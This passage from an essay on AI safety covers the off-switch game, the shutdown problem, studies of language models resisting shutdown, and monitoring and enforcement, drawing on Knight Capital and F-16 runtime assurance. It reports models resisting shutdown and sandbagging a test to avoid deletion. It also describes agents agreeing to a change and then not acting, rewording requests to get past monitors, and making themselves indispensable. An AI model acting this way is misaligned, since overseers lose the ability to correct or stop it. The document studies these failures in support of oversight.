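In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe one is worth 1. Only the human knows which case applies. One robot in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. This robot rates the risky action higher in both cases, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. The robot is uncertain, but none of the possibilities it considers is the true one. The −50 outcome happens in one case in twenty, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs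 everything the human can gain by giving good orders. Adding a shutdown command that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help.

The safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues may not catch such errors. Carey describes a robot that can't tell two actions apart, so its model predicts every order perfectly while the robot carries out the wrong action. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the dispute as whether a robot's willingness to disobey is a feature, as Milli and colleagues thought, or a bug, as Carey thought.

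The 2016 theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, so Carey's example doesn't refute it. But the example does limit how useful the theorem is to designers, because uncertainty makes a robot willing to accept correction only for the kinds of error it considers possible.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is the more general task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Elliott Thornley proposed this formulation in 2024 and proved theorems suggesting that the three requirements are hard to combine.

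One theorem, which Thorstad explains in detail, concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. If continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5, trying to prevent the press is worth 9, and trying to cause it is worth 1, so the agent would try to prevent the press. If shutdown were worth 12, the options would be worth 11, 10.2 and 11.8, in the same order, so the agent would try to cause the press. The agent has a reason to interfere unless continuing and shutting down are worth exactly the same.

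Thornley made six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better, treats outcomes it is indifferent between as interchangeable, and considers its own later choices when it plans. It also doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result.

Designers could try to make the two values equal by rewarding the robot for shutting down, but Carey showed that this is fragile. If the reward is too large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly. In another version, the reward equals the value the robot expects to gain once it reaches the point where people can stop it. The robot then has no reason to resist at that point, but it may still avoid reaching it for even a tiny gain, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something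 else.

In a related result, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent can also tamper with its own reward signal, no single reward function can satisfy all five of the paper's criteria for corrigibility across the environments it considers. The paper proposes using several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has met the safety requirements.

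Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem doesn't cover an agent that someone has just asked to shut down. As in the off-switch game, the request gives the agent new information. If people urgently want it to stop, continuing may be disastrous, so an agent that would otherwise keep working may now prefer to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to tampering with the button after they have asked it to stop, which contradicts Thornley's last assumption.

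Thorstad's reply works only if the agent cares about people's wishes and interprets them correctly. Thornley doubts that developers can make agents always do what people want, and thinks it would be hard to directly train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly obedient agent can still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The disagreement is largely about how wrong an agent's values are likely to be. Carey's faulty robot shows that even an agent designed to care about people's wishes can ignore a request to stop.

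Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent has no preference for a longer life over a shorter one, so it has no reason to prevent or cause shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents in gridworlds to approximate this. They scored an agent's neutrality between possible lengths $l$ as

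$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l),$$

which is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely. They measured its usefulness by comparing its score with the best possible score for the length of each run. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad argues that this neutrality greatly reduces what an agent achieves. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the measure never compares a short run with a long one. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Whether neutrality is worth this loss depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown and how much harm it could do.

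### Willing and forced shutdown

The designs described so far are meant to make the system willing to shut down. The alternative is to put the switch where the system can't reach it, for example by using a relay in another room to cut the power. *Human Control* (2023) formalizes this distinction by separating the shutdown itself from the system's decision to obey, which a forced shutdown doesn't depend on.

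A system will shut down willingly only if its goals, its beliefs and its model of the people in charge are all accurate enough to give it a reason to stop. Such a system may also cooperate in ways that an external switch can't ensure, such as putting down what it is carrying or explaining what it has left unfinished. A forced shutdown depends much less on the system's judgement, but the switch must control everything that needs to stop. *Human Control* counts a system as shut down only if its subagents have stopped too, so cutting the power to one machine is not enough if a program the system started is still running elsewhere.

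In Carey's example, forced shutdown turns an expected loss into a gain. If the robot's code makes it obey every shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that ignores the order. Working robots then produce 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the command works, it will, and the expected loss returns.

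Even a forced shutdown depends partly on the system's incentives. Carey proposed combining the two approaches in a shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for people to verify. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its designers have made serious mistakes elsewhere. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not construct one.

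### Why language models continue through shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading language models sometimes carried on through a shutdown to complete a task. After an early report of this work in 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated whether the models wanted to survive or were confused about which instruction came first. They describe their experiments in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

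Gemini 2.5 Pro received a series of maths problems, then a shutdown notice before it could submit its answers. The table shows how often it complied immediately in 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, with directions for complying | 100% |
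| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% figure covers only the runs in which Gemini complied immediately. The researchers counted any other response as a failure, including an attempt to submit its answers early, so Gemini did not necessarily resist in the other 93% of runs. They also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on the last three versions, and both complied in every run.

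These results are strong evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the behaviour in this test. Gemini's reasoning supports this explanation. When it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning cited the need to finish its task or at least save its progress. But the successful instructions set a priority and also explained how to comply, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which makes the test less informative about what it would do if the threat seemed real.

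Clearer instructions have worked better in some models than in others. According to Thorstad's account of the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, telling models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Even when the instruction put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction came in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The Google DeepMind researchers tried these prompts in their own version of the test and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. They concluded that the test was too sensitive to wording to reveal a mild preference for survival.

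A commenter on their post argued that unclear instructions and self-preservation are not really competing explanations, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following the reasoning that safety researchers had warned about. On this view, a clear instruction works only because current models give more weight to instructions than to that reasoning. Someone replied that the experiment supported only the claim that models avoid shutdown to complete a particular task, not the claim that a general tendency towards self-preservation emerges from training.

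The commenter is right that an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, as the parcel robot shows. But the source of the resistance matters in practice, because a developer can remove a conflict between two instructions by rewriting them, whereas a tendency acquired in training might reappear in situations the instructions don't cover.

In a 2026 study, Biyani and colleagues gave models six different reasons to stop. In all three of their datasets, models complied most often when the task was cancelled, as one would expect if models resist stopping mainly because it prevents them from completing the task. In recordings of real programming sessions, models failed to comply with 0.3% of cancellations, compared with 2.7% of plain orders to stop. About 61% of the failures in those recordings came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The study covers only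 goals that people gave the models, and it could not detect an agent that had persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found evidence that an agent's own fate can matter too. They tested 15 models in simulated workplaces where a person let the agent make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the change as self-preservation, whatever the reason. This occurred in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad enough to include behavior that may be reasonable, such as handing the decision back to the person, which Claude Haiku 5.5 often did.

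Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the episodes with self-preservation, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. Stated reasons can be misleading, but the results of changing the scenarios supported these. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of all episodes in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. Reducing the risk that the work would fail without the agent roughly halved the cases in which agents cited the task, but did not change those in which they cited their own fate.

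Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in who or what would be harmed. In a short knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. Concern for other people could matter more. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

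These findings seem to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiment, in which the prospect of replacement made no difference, possibly because the DeepMind researchers told the models exactly what to do, while Zhang and colleagues left the decision to the agents. Models may follow a clear order to shut down but still be influenced by what would happen to them when they have a choice. The studies used different models and tasks, so a direct test would have to vary the clarity of the order and the consequences for the agent within the same scenarios.

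Agents were also less able to block a change that did not depend on their cooperation. In 12 scenarios, the agent had to carry out the change itself. Agents showed self-preservation in 30% of these episodes, and in 82% of those cases the change did not happen, usually because the agent agreed to it and then never acted. When the change was scheduled to go ahead unless the agent interfered, self-preservation rose to 35% of episodes, but agents blocked the change in fewer than half of those cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest making the desired outcome the default and logging any interference so that people can reverse it.

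## Why understanding and correction were put in one category

A linear probe and a stop button are very different pieces of engineering, yet DeepMind's team placed both under assurance. Short accounts of the 2018 post record this grouping without giving an argument for it. The following argument is therefore a reconstruction, with four premises:

1. Designers will not prevent every fault in advance.
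2. Some faults show only in a finished system.
3. Detecting a fault prevents no harm if nobody can act on it, and acting without detecting anything is blind.
4. Monitoring and enforcement both work whatever caused the fault.

If all four are true, people who run an AI system need a second line of defence behind good design. That defence has to include both monitoring and enforcement, and it makes sense to treat it separately from specification and robustness.

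### Faults that escape the designers

Russell and colleagues gave one reason to expect such faults. Engineers can't prove that a system's formal requirements are the right ones, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check them against. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that with machine learning it is also hard to assess whether the controls on a system cover everything they should. Errors are hard to trace because the system has no separate modules, and new capabilities often emerge at unpredictable times during training.

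The first premise is weaker for small, conventional programs. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

A trading accident illustrates the second premise. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that no review of its new software would have revealed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. A technician had copied the new program to only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new program reactivated it. A change in 2005 had disabled the old code's check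 for whether an order was complete, so the code kept sending orders. Anyone who inspected the eighth server could have found the mistake, but Knight did not require a second technician to check the server.

"Finished" is slightly too strong, since developers can also inspect a partly trained model. The argument depends only on the system having some faults that are absent from the plans.

### Detecting without stopping, and stopping without detecting

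When the market opened that morning, senior staff at Knight saw on the firm's monitoring tool that a large position was building up. The tool was not linked to the router, the software that sent orders, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. The router made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, which eventually cost Knight roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's monitoring was poor too. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Better monitoring might have prevented the entire loss if someone had then repaired the server or kept it out of the market.

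A simple model shows how the value of detection depends on the ability to stop. It is purely an illustration: neither the formula nor the numbers come from DeepMind's team or from data on a real system. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which $h = 10$ are harmful and $b = 9{,}990$ are benign. A monitor raises an alarm for a share $t = 0.9$ of the harmful actions and a share $f = 0.01$ of the benign ones. Each alarm triggers an attempt to stop the action, which works with probability $s$. Stopping a harmful action averts a loss of $L = 1{,}000$, and stopping a benign one costs $c = 5$. The monthly value of the whole arrangement is

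$$V = s\,(h\,t\,L - b\,f\,c).$$

With these numbers, the bracket is $9{,}000 - 499.5$, so $V$ is about $8{,}500s$. About eleven in twelve alarms are false, but the arrangement is still worthwhile because a harmful action is 200 times as bad as a needless stop. But if stops never work, $V$ is zero no matter how good the monitor is.

| Arrangement | $s$ | $t$ | $f$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, and stops always work | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 8,500 |
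| Monitor, and stops work half the time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 4,250 |
| Monitor, and stops never work | 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| No monitor, and the operator stops one action in ten at random | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3,995 |
| No monitor, and the operator stops everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | −39,950 |

Stopping is worthwhile only when $t/f$ exceeds $bc/(hL)$, which is about 5 here, so the monitor must be at least five times as likely to flag a harmful action as a benign one. Stopping actions at random gives a ratio of 1, so it loses money even with a perfect switch.

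Blind enforcement is sometimes sensible, though. An agent that only summarises documents has no reason to transfer money, so its operator can block every transfer without watching for suspicious ones. In the model, $b$ is then close to zero for transfers, so blocking them all loses almost nothing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends restrictions such as separate permissions for each tool and caps on spending, but warns that stricter rules may block harmless but unusual actions. The second half of the third premise therefore applies mainly to actions that the agent needs for its work and are only occasionally harmful.

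In the model, a stop is equally likely to work on harmful and benign actions. If the system instead accepted every needless stop but resisted 95% of the stops that would prevent harm, the benefit would fall to 450 while the loss stayed at 499.5, which is slightly worse than having no monitor. An operator who tested the switch only during ordinary work would not discover this.

It also assumes that blocking one action has no effect on the next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that if blocking changes what an agent tries later, error rates measured without blocking may not predict the results with it. For example, if a monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, an agent that rewords its request after each block has a 41% chance of getting through within five attempts. Finding this out requires studying monitoring and blocking together, which is another reason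 to put them in one category.

### What a monitor that can halt a program can enforce

Computer-security researchers studied monitors that halt programs well before 2018. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program might do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances.

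One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and switches to the second when the program reads a file. After that, it halts the program at any attempt to send a message.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which in this technical sense are rules that some definite bad event never happens. Let $\sigma$ be one run of the program, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, and $\tau$ any continuation. A set $P$ of permitted runs is a safety property if

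$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P.$$

Every forbidden run must therefore break the rule within a finite number of steps, in a way that no later step can correct. The rule "every customer who pays eventually receives the service" doesn't qualify, because the service could still arrive however long the customer has waited. A ban on leaking information doesn't qualify either, because whether one value reveals another depends partly on other possible runs, and the monitor observes only one.

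A rule must be a safety property for a monitor to enforce it, but that is not sufficient. The monitor must also receive accurate information about the program, be able to stop it, and be protected from interference by it. Suppose a rule says that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can time the wait, but halting the program does not prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead, halting the program is enough to keep the limit from being exceeded.

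In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues added this limit to the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One example rule forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can block the next login, so the rule is enforceable. Another rule, which requires a delivery within three time units of a request, is unenforceable. The monitor can't make the delivery happen or stop time from passing, so it can only detect the violation. The distinction makes the third premise more precise, since whether detection can prevent harm depends on which actions the monitor controls.

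The result also applies to AI agents. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that monitors agents' tool calls, takes Schneider's theorem as its theoretical limit. Ray's example is an assistant that handles e-mail and payments. It may not send personal information to unapproved recipients, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any recipient, or send anything after the user withdraws access. Software can check exactly whether a transfer exceeds the limit and whether the user has withdrawn access. Recognising personal information takes judgement, so the monitor can enforce the first rule only as reliably as its classifier recognises such information.

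Some harms from AI may not fit Schneider's form. If an assistant gradually misleads a user over many conversations, there may be no single step at which a monitor could establish that the harm has happened. People would then need to understand the system more broadly than a step-by-step monitor allows.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and radioed three times for the student to recover, but could not take over the controls. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up.

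That system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, is an example of runtime assurance. "Assurance" here has the safety-engineering sense, but the mechanism combines monitoring with enforcement. In a common design, the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the state of the aircraft and the commands of its main controller. When trouble is close, the monitor hands over to a simpler backup controller:

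$$u_{\text{actual}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{backup}} & \text{if the aircraft is near the edge of its safe region,} \\ u_{\text{main}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The safe region depends on what the backup controller can do. Take the simpler case of a car heading for a wall. If the car is $d$ metres away, travels at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $a$, it can stop in time only if

$$v^2 \leq 2ad.$$

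At 15 metres per second, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop. With worn brakes that manage only 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 113 metres. At 50 metres from the wall, only the car with good brakes can still stop in time. Engineers therefore can't decide when the alarm should sound until they know how good the brakes are.

The aircraft example supports the grouping more strongly than Knight's accident does, because the design of the aircraft's monitor depends on the design of its backup. Knight's staff could have bought a better monitoring tool and a better stop button from separate suppliers.

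The aircraft system also supports the fourth premise. It pulls the plane up if a collision is imminent, whether the main controller is an unconscious pilot or a faulty neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't need to verify the safety mechanism again each time they change the main controller. NASA's *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* describes Simplex as an emerging way to allow AI and other unverified software into aircraft.

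The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a check could have caught the runaway orders even if no one knew about the eighth server.

But a check can catch harm regardless of its cause only if its designers know what harm looks like. A rule like "do not mislead the user" is much harder to write than "do not hit the ground." Monitoring also can't catch a specification fault if the monitor uses the same mistaken specification. If the designers both reward and monitor the robot vacuum by the amount of dirt it collects, the monitor won't detect its cheating.

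The handover also requires a safe backup. An F-16 can level its wings and climb, but engineers may struggle to prove that another machine's backup is safe in every situation. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) proposes checks during operation so that designers don't need to verify the backup in advance.

False alarms were a particular concern in the F-16 project. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A false alarm can therefore do far more harm than the earlier formula's $c$, because it may reduce $s$ to zero for every later emergency. The engineers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and gave pilots an off-switch for the safety system.

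### Stopping as something an agent learns

A critic could object that much of enforcement is specification, because developers use training to shape an agent's willingness to be stopped, and DeepMind researchers classified interruptibility as a specification problem in 2017. Ecoffet and colleagues also described assurance problems as intertwined with the incentives an agent acquires.

One reply is that the 2018 categories sort work by its purpose, not by when people do it. Builders install a fire door before anyone uses the building, but its purpose is to limit the damage after a fire starts. Similarly, developers may train an agent to accept interruption in case they have made a mistake elsewhere.

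This answers the objection as far as classification goes, but in practice the training that gave an agent the wrong goals may also have failed to make it willing to stop. Willing shutdown is then most likely to fail when people need it most, as with the system that resists 95% of useful stops. Forced shutdown, such as by a power relay in another room, depends much less on the agent's training, so the fourth premise holds better for it than for willing shutdown.

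### Monitoring that leads to retraining

Another objection is that monitoring can be valuable without any off-switch. Suppose stops never work in the earlier model, but developers study the nine harmful actions that the monitor flags each month. They retrain the agent, and harmful actions fall from ten a month to four. This averts losses of 6,000 a month, although the formula gives the monitor a value of zero. The ICLR organisers also counted help with fixing faults as part of monitoring. A company that finds a fault before release may not need to stop anything, because it can hold the model back.

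Defenders of the grouping can answer that retraining is a form of correction. Developers have to replace the running model to benefit from retraining, and a model that could prevent its replacement would keep causing harm. Retraining is also too slow for some failures. Knight's router did its damage in 45 minutes, so a fix the next day would not have prevented the loss. If developers train directly against the monitor's alarms, the agent may also learn to avoid detection instead of improving.

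Given these replies, only a weaker version of the third premise holds. People do need some way to act on what they detect, but repairing a system, retraining it or declining to release it can be enough. Monitoring depends specifically on enforcement when a system is already running and could do serious harm before anyone can change it.

Enforcement can also happen after an agent has acted. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) proposes checking each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions and adding a layer that reverses or halts the agent's activity if monitoring detects a violation. Reversal makes late detection more useful when the action can be undone. For example, an operator can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't undo the disclosure of a private e-mail to a stranger.

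### Ngo's defence and Shah's reply

Soon after the 2018 post appeared, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo defended the framework more briefly. He considered it an improvement on the earlier division into specification and robustness because it separates the properties we want an AI system to have from the mechanisms that could control or limit the damage if it lacks those properties. Specification and robustness cover the properties, and assurance covers the mechanisms.

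Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, also liked the framework and arrived at a similar category while commenting on a fellowship's list of research topics. Shah suggested broadening "interpretability" to cover anything that lets an operator test whether specification and reliability are working, and enforce that they are. Shah then noticed that the result was close to DeepMind's three categories. This is modest evidence that the grouping is natural, although Shah had already read the post.

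Ngo also worried that the framework did not make scalability a core concern. A safety method that works on systems at or below human level may fail on a superintelligent one. Shah replied that scalability is something we want from solutions, whereas the post classified problems.

Shah's reply works well for specification and robustness. Giving a system the right purpose is the same problem at every level of ability, even if the solutions change. The reply works less well for assurance if, as Ngo's defence implies, assurance is a category of mechanisms. It is then reasonable to ask of the category itself whether its mechanisms will still work on more capable systems.

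Aerospace engineers have a similar worry. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) asks whether engineers can make the monitor and the backup easier to verify than the learned component they supervise. In its demonstration, a learned component estimated an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, and monitors built from conventional algorithms helped keep the aircraft on the pavement. An aircraft's position stays fairly simple to check however complicated the steering software becomes, but checking an AI system's business plan for a hidden danger may require nearly as much skill as writing the plan. The scalability problem is therefore most serious where harm has no simple outward sign.

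### An understood system without a switch, and an opaque one with a switch

Engineers might completely understand a satellite's short control program but be unable to send it commands because its radio receiver has failed. They could predict that it will fire its thruster on Thursday and drift into the path of another satellite, but they couldn't prevent it. A warehouse robot, on the other hand, might run on a neural network nobody can interpret but have a reliable power switch on the wall.

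In the 2018 framework's terms, the satellite has monitoring without enforcement. The engineers' knowledge is still useful, because they can warn the operators of the other satellite, who may be able to move it. It would have been much more useful before launch, when the engineers could still have changed the program. If they had proved then that the program could never cause a collision, they would not have needed a switch to guard against one. Schneider likewise says that a program proved safe by analysis needs no enforcement while it runs.

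The robot's switch is a means of enforcement, but it is useful only if someone or something watches the robot. A supervisor who sees it heading for a worker can cut the power without knowing why it chose that route. Watching the robot in this way is behavioural inspection, a form of monitoring. The switch won't help if the robot has been putting the wrong labels on medicine and nobody notices for a month. Interpretability might reveal a fault like that earlier, if it worked well enough.

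The two examples suggest that enforcement depends more on detection than on explanation. The F-16's collision system worked without any information about why the pilot was not pulling up. A probe that flags dangerous requests can also trigger a stop even if nobody knows what it is responding to. A detailed account of how a network reaches its decisions may be more useful to the developers who have to redesign it than to the operator who can shut it off.

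## How monitoring separated from enforcement

In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, began publishing a series of introductory briefs on AI safety. CSET kept DeepMind's terms specification, robustness and assurance, but defined assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. None of its three definitions mentions stopping a system. The satellite with the failed radio receiver would have assurance in this sense, although its engineers can't prevent the collision they foresee.

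The other briefs in the series have a similar emphasis. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, introduced interpretability as a means to assurance, and the remaining titles concern adversarial examples, specification and estimates of uncertainty. CSET set aside some practical problems of deployment, such as training operators to work with AI systems. Part of enforcement might belong among those problems, including the kind of halting procedure that Knight Capital lacked. But designing an agent that accepts interruption is a technical problem, and it doesn't clearly fit any of the three definitions.

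### Monitoring as a category of its own

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, did without assurance altogether. They divided research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which means reducing hazards in a model's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. Monitoring had three parts:

- Anomaly detection warns operators about unusual events and new kinds of misuse.
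- Work on representative outputs tries to make a model's claims and stated confidence reflect what it knows.
- Work on hidden functionality looks for abilities that nobody expected and for backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker has planted and can trigger later.

The work on representative outputs includes calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns probability $p$, a share $p$ are correct:

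$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence } p) = p.$$

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted calibrated models partly so that people would know when to overrule them. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% when it classifies whether each scan in a set shows a tumour, but only 70% of its answers are correct. A radiologist is right about 80% of the scans. If their mistakes are unrelated, the radiologist is more likely to be right when they disagree. Someone who believed the model's stated confidence would think the model was more likely to be right and keep its answer.

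Calibration and anomaly detection help people decide when to intervene, but don't give them the means to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a detector could trigger a fail-safe policy or help determine when to stop an agent, but the research they proposed is about the detector. They cited the off-switch game under alignment, when discussing self-preservation as an unintended goal and agents that are uncertain about their objectives.

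They also urged large research groups to start scanning models for dangerous capabilities that nobody had yet observed. If a scan found one, they proposed training the model differently or making it forget the capability, but warned that the capability might only seem to have gone. They suggested testing the detection methods by planting hidden behaviour in a model and looking for it, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2026 with models trained to commit sabotage.

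### Assurance as a stage of checking

*AI Alignment*, a 2023 survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues, used "assurance" for one stage in a repeating cycle. Developers first train a system to follow people's intentions, including in unfamiliar conditions. They then assess the system and govern its use, and the findings feed into the next round of training. Assurance is the assessment stage, which consists of safety evaluations, interpretability and checks on whether the system respects human values.

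Ji and colleagues placed stopping a system under controllability, one of the survey's four objectives for alignment. A controllable system lets people intervene and doesn't resist shutdown or changes to its goals. They treated controllability as a main objective of evaluations for extreme risks and a secondary objective of interpretability. It was also a main objective of several training methods, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. The survey therefore still connected inspecting a system with controlling it. Many kinds of research might contribute to stopping a system, but stopping had no research area of its own.

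Their chapter on assurance does discuss methods that intervene in a system, giving each a paragraph before turning to measurement. One is machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons, from a trained model. Another uses a more trusted AI system to supervise one that may be misaligned.

### DeepMind's plans in 2023 and 2025

By 2023, DeepMind's alignment team divided its work into components and enablers. Components were methods for building an aligned model, such as helping people supervise work that is hard to judge and preventing a model from pursuing the wrong goal in new situations. Enablers detected models with dangerous properties, which made it easier to get the components right. They included mechanistic interpretability, capability evaluations, and cross-examination, which checks a model's answers for inconsistencies.

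The team wanted to use this information to steer training. It pictured training as a path through a space of possible models, some aligned and others capable of catastrophic harm. If researchers found that training had started to reward deception at a certain point, they could apply an alignment technique there to direct training towards an aligned model. The team thought it an advantage that researchers could restart training, choose all the data and examine the model's internals.

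Off-switches had no role in this outline. They would have been of little use for its main purpose, because the plan depended on catching faults during training, when developers can correct them before anyone relies on the model. The team hoped its methods would make a difference before a model became dangerous, and did not expect them to withstand a misaligned superintelligence. It thought that corrigibility would not come naturally to AI systems but did not consider the problem unsolvable. The outline was high-level, unofficial and unfinished, so the omission is some evidence of the team's priorities but doesn't show that nobody at DeepMind was working on shutdown.

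In their 2025 plan for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues described two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. The second limits the damage if training fails, by treating the model much as a company would treat an employee it does not trust. Interpretability is still an enabler, and it supports both lines. The parts of the 2018 category are spread across the plan:

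| Part of assurance in 2018 | Place in the 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | An enabler for training, monitoring and checks on the finished model |
| Testing behaviour | Dangerous-capability evaluations and stress tests |
| Watching a system in use | Monitoring, in the second line of defence |
| Restricting a system | Access controls and sandboxes, in the second line of defence |
| Stopping a running system | One possible response to a monitor's alarm |
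| Making a system accept correction | A goal for training, among the "safer design patterns" |

Monitoring and enforcement did not separate completely, because Shah and colleagues define monitoring as both detecting dangerous actions and responding to them. They describe three main responses. The operator can shut the system down and fall back on a more trusted one, send the case for a detailed audit, or replace the suspicious action with a safer one. To find a replacement, the operator can ask the same model for several alternatives and use the least suspicious. If they all look suspicious, the operator has more reason to order an audit.

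Shah and colleagues think shutdown has large downsides, and that even an extremely high-confidence alarm should usually lead to an audit instead, except in uses where a fast response is critical. When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one conversation in a million involves serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 99% of these conversations but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A million conversations would then produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. A large company could review the flagged conversations, but it could not run a useful service if it shut the model down for every alarm.

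Shutdown can also be unsafe if an agent is managing something that needs constant adjustment. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent planning to cause harm later would have an incentive to make itself indispensable so that nobody would turn it off. They suggest regular drills in which the fallback system takes over. These might not be enough against a very capable agent, which could predict the fallback's actions and arrange for them to produce the outcome the agent was pursuing.

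The plan also treats corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, differently from the earlier work on interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong had looked for learning rules with a provable guarantee. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to train a model to be corrigible just by choosing suitable data and rewards. They hope that corrigible agents differ clearly from those that only appear corrigible, so that the training will carry over to new situations. They do not expect corrigibility to arise by default, and they think it may eventually conflict with the demand for agents that check in less often. The plan has four paragraphs on corrigibility and about ten pages on interpretability.

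### The growth of interpretability and evaluations

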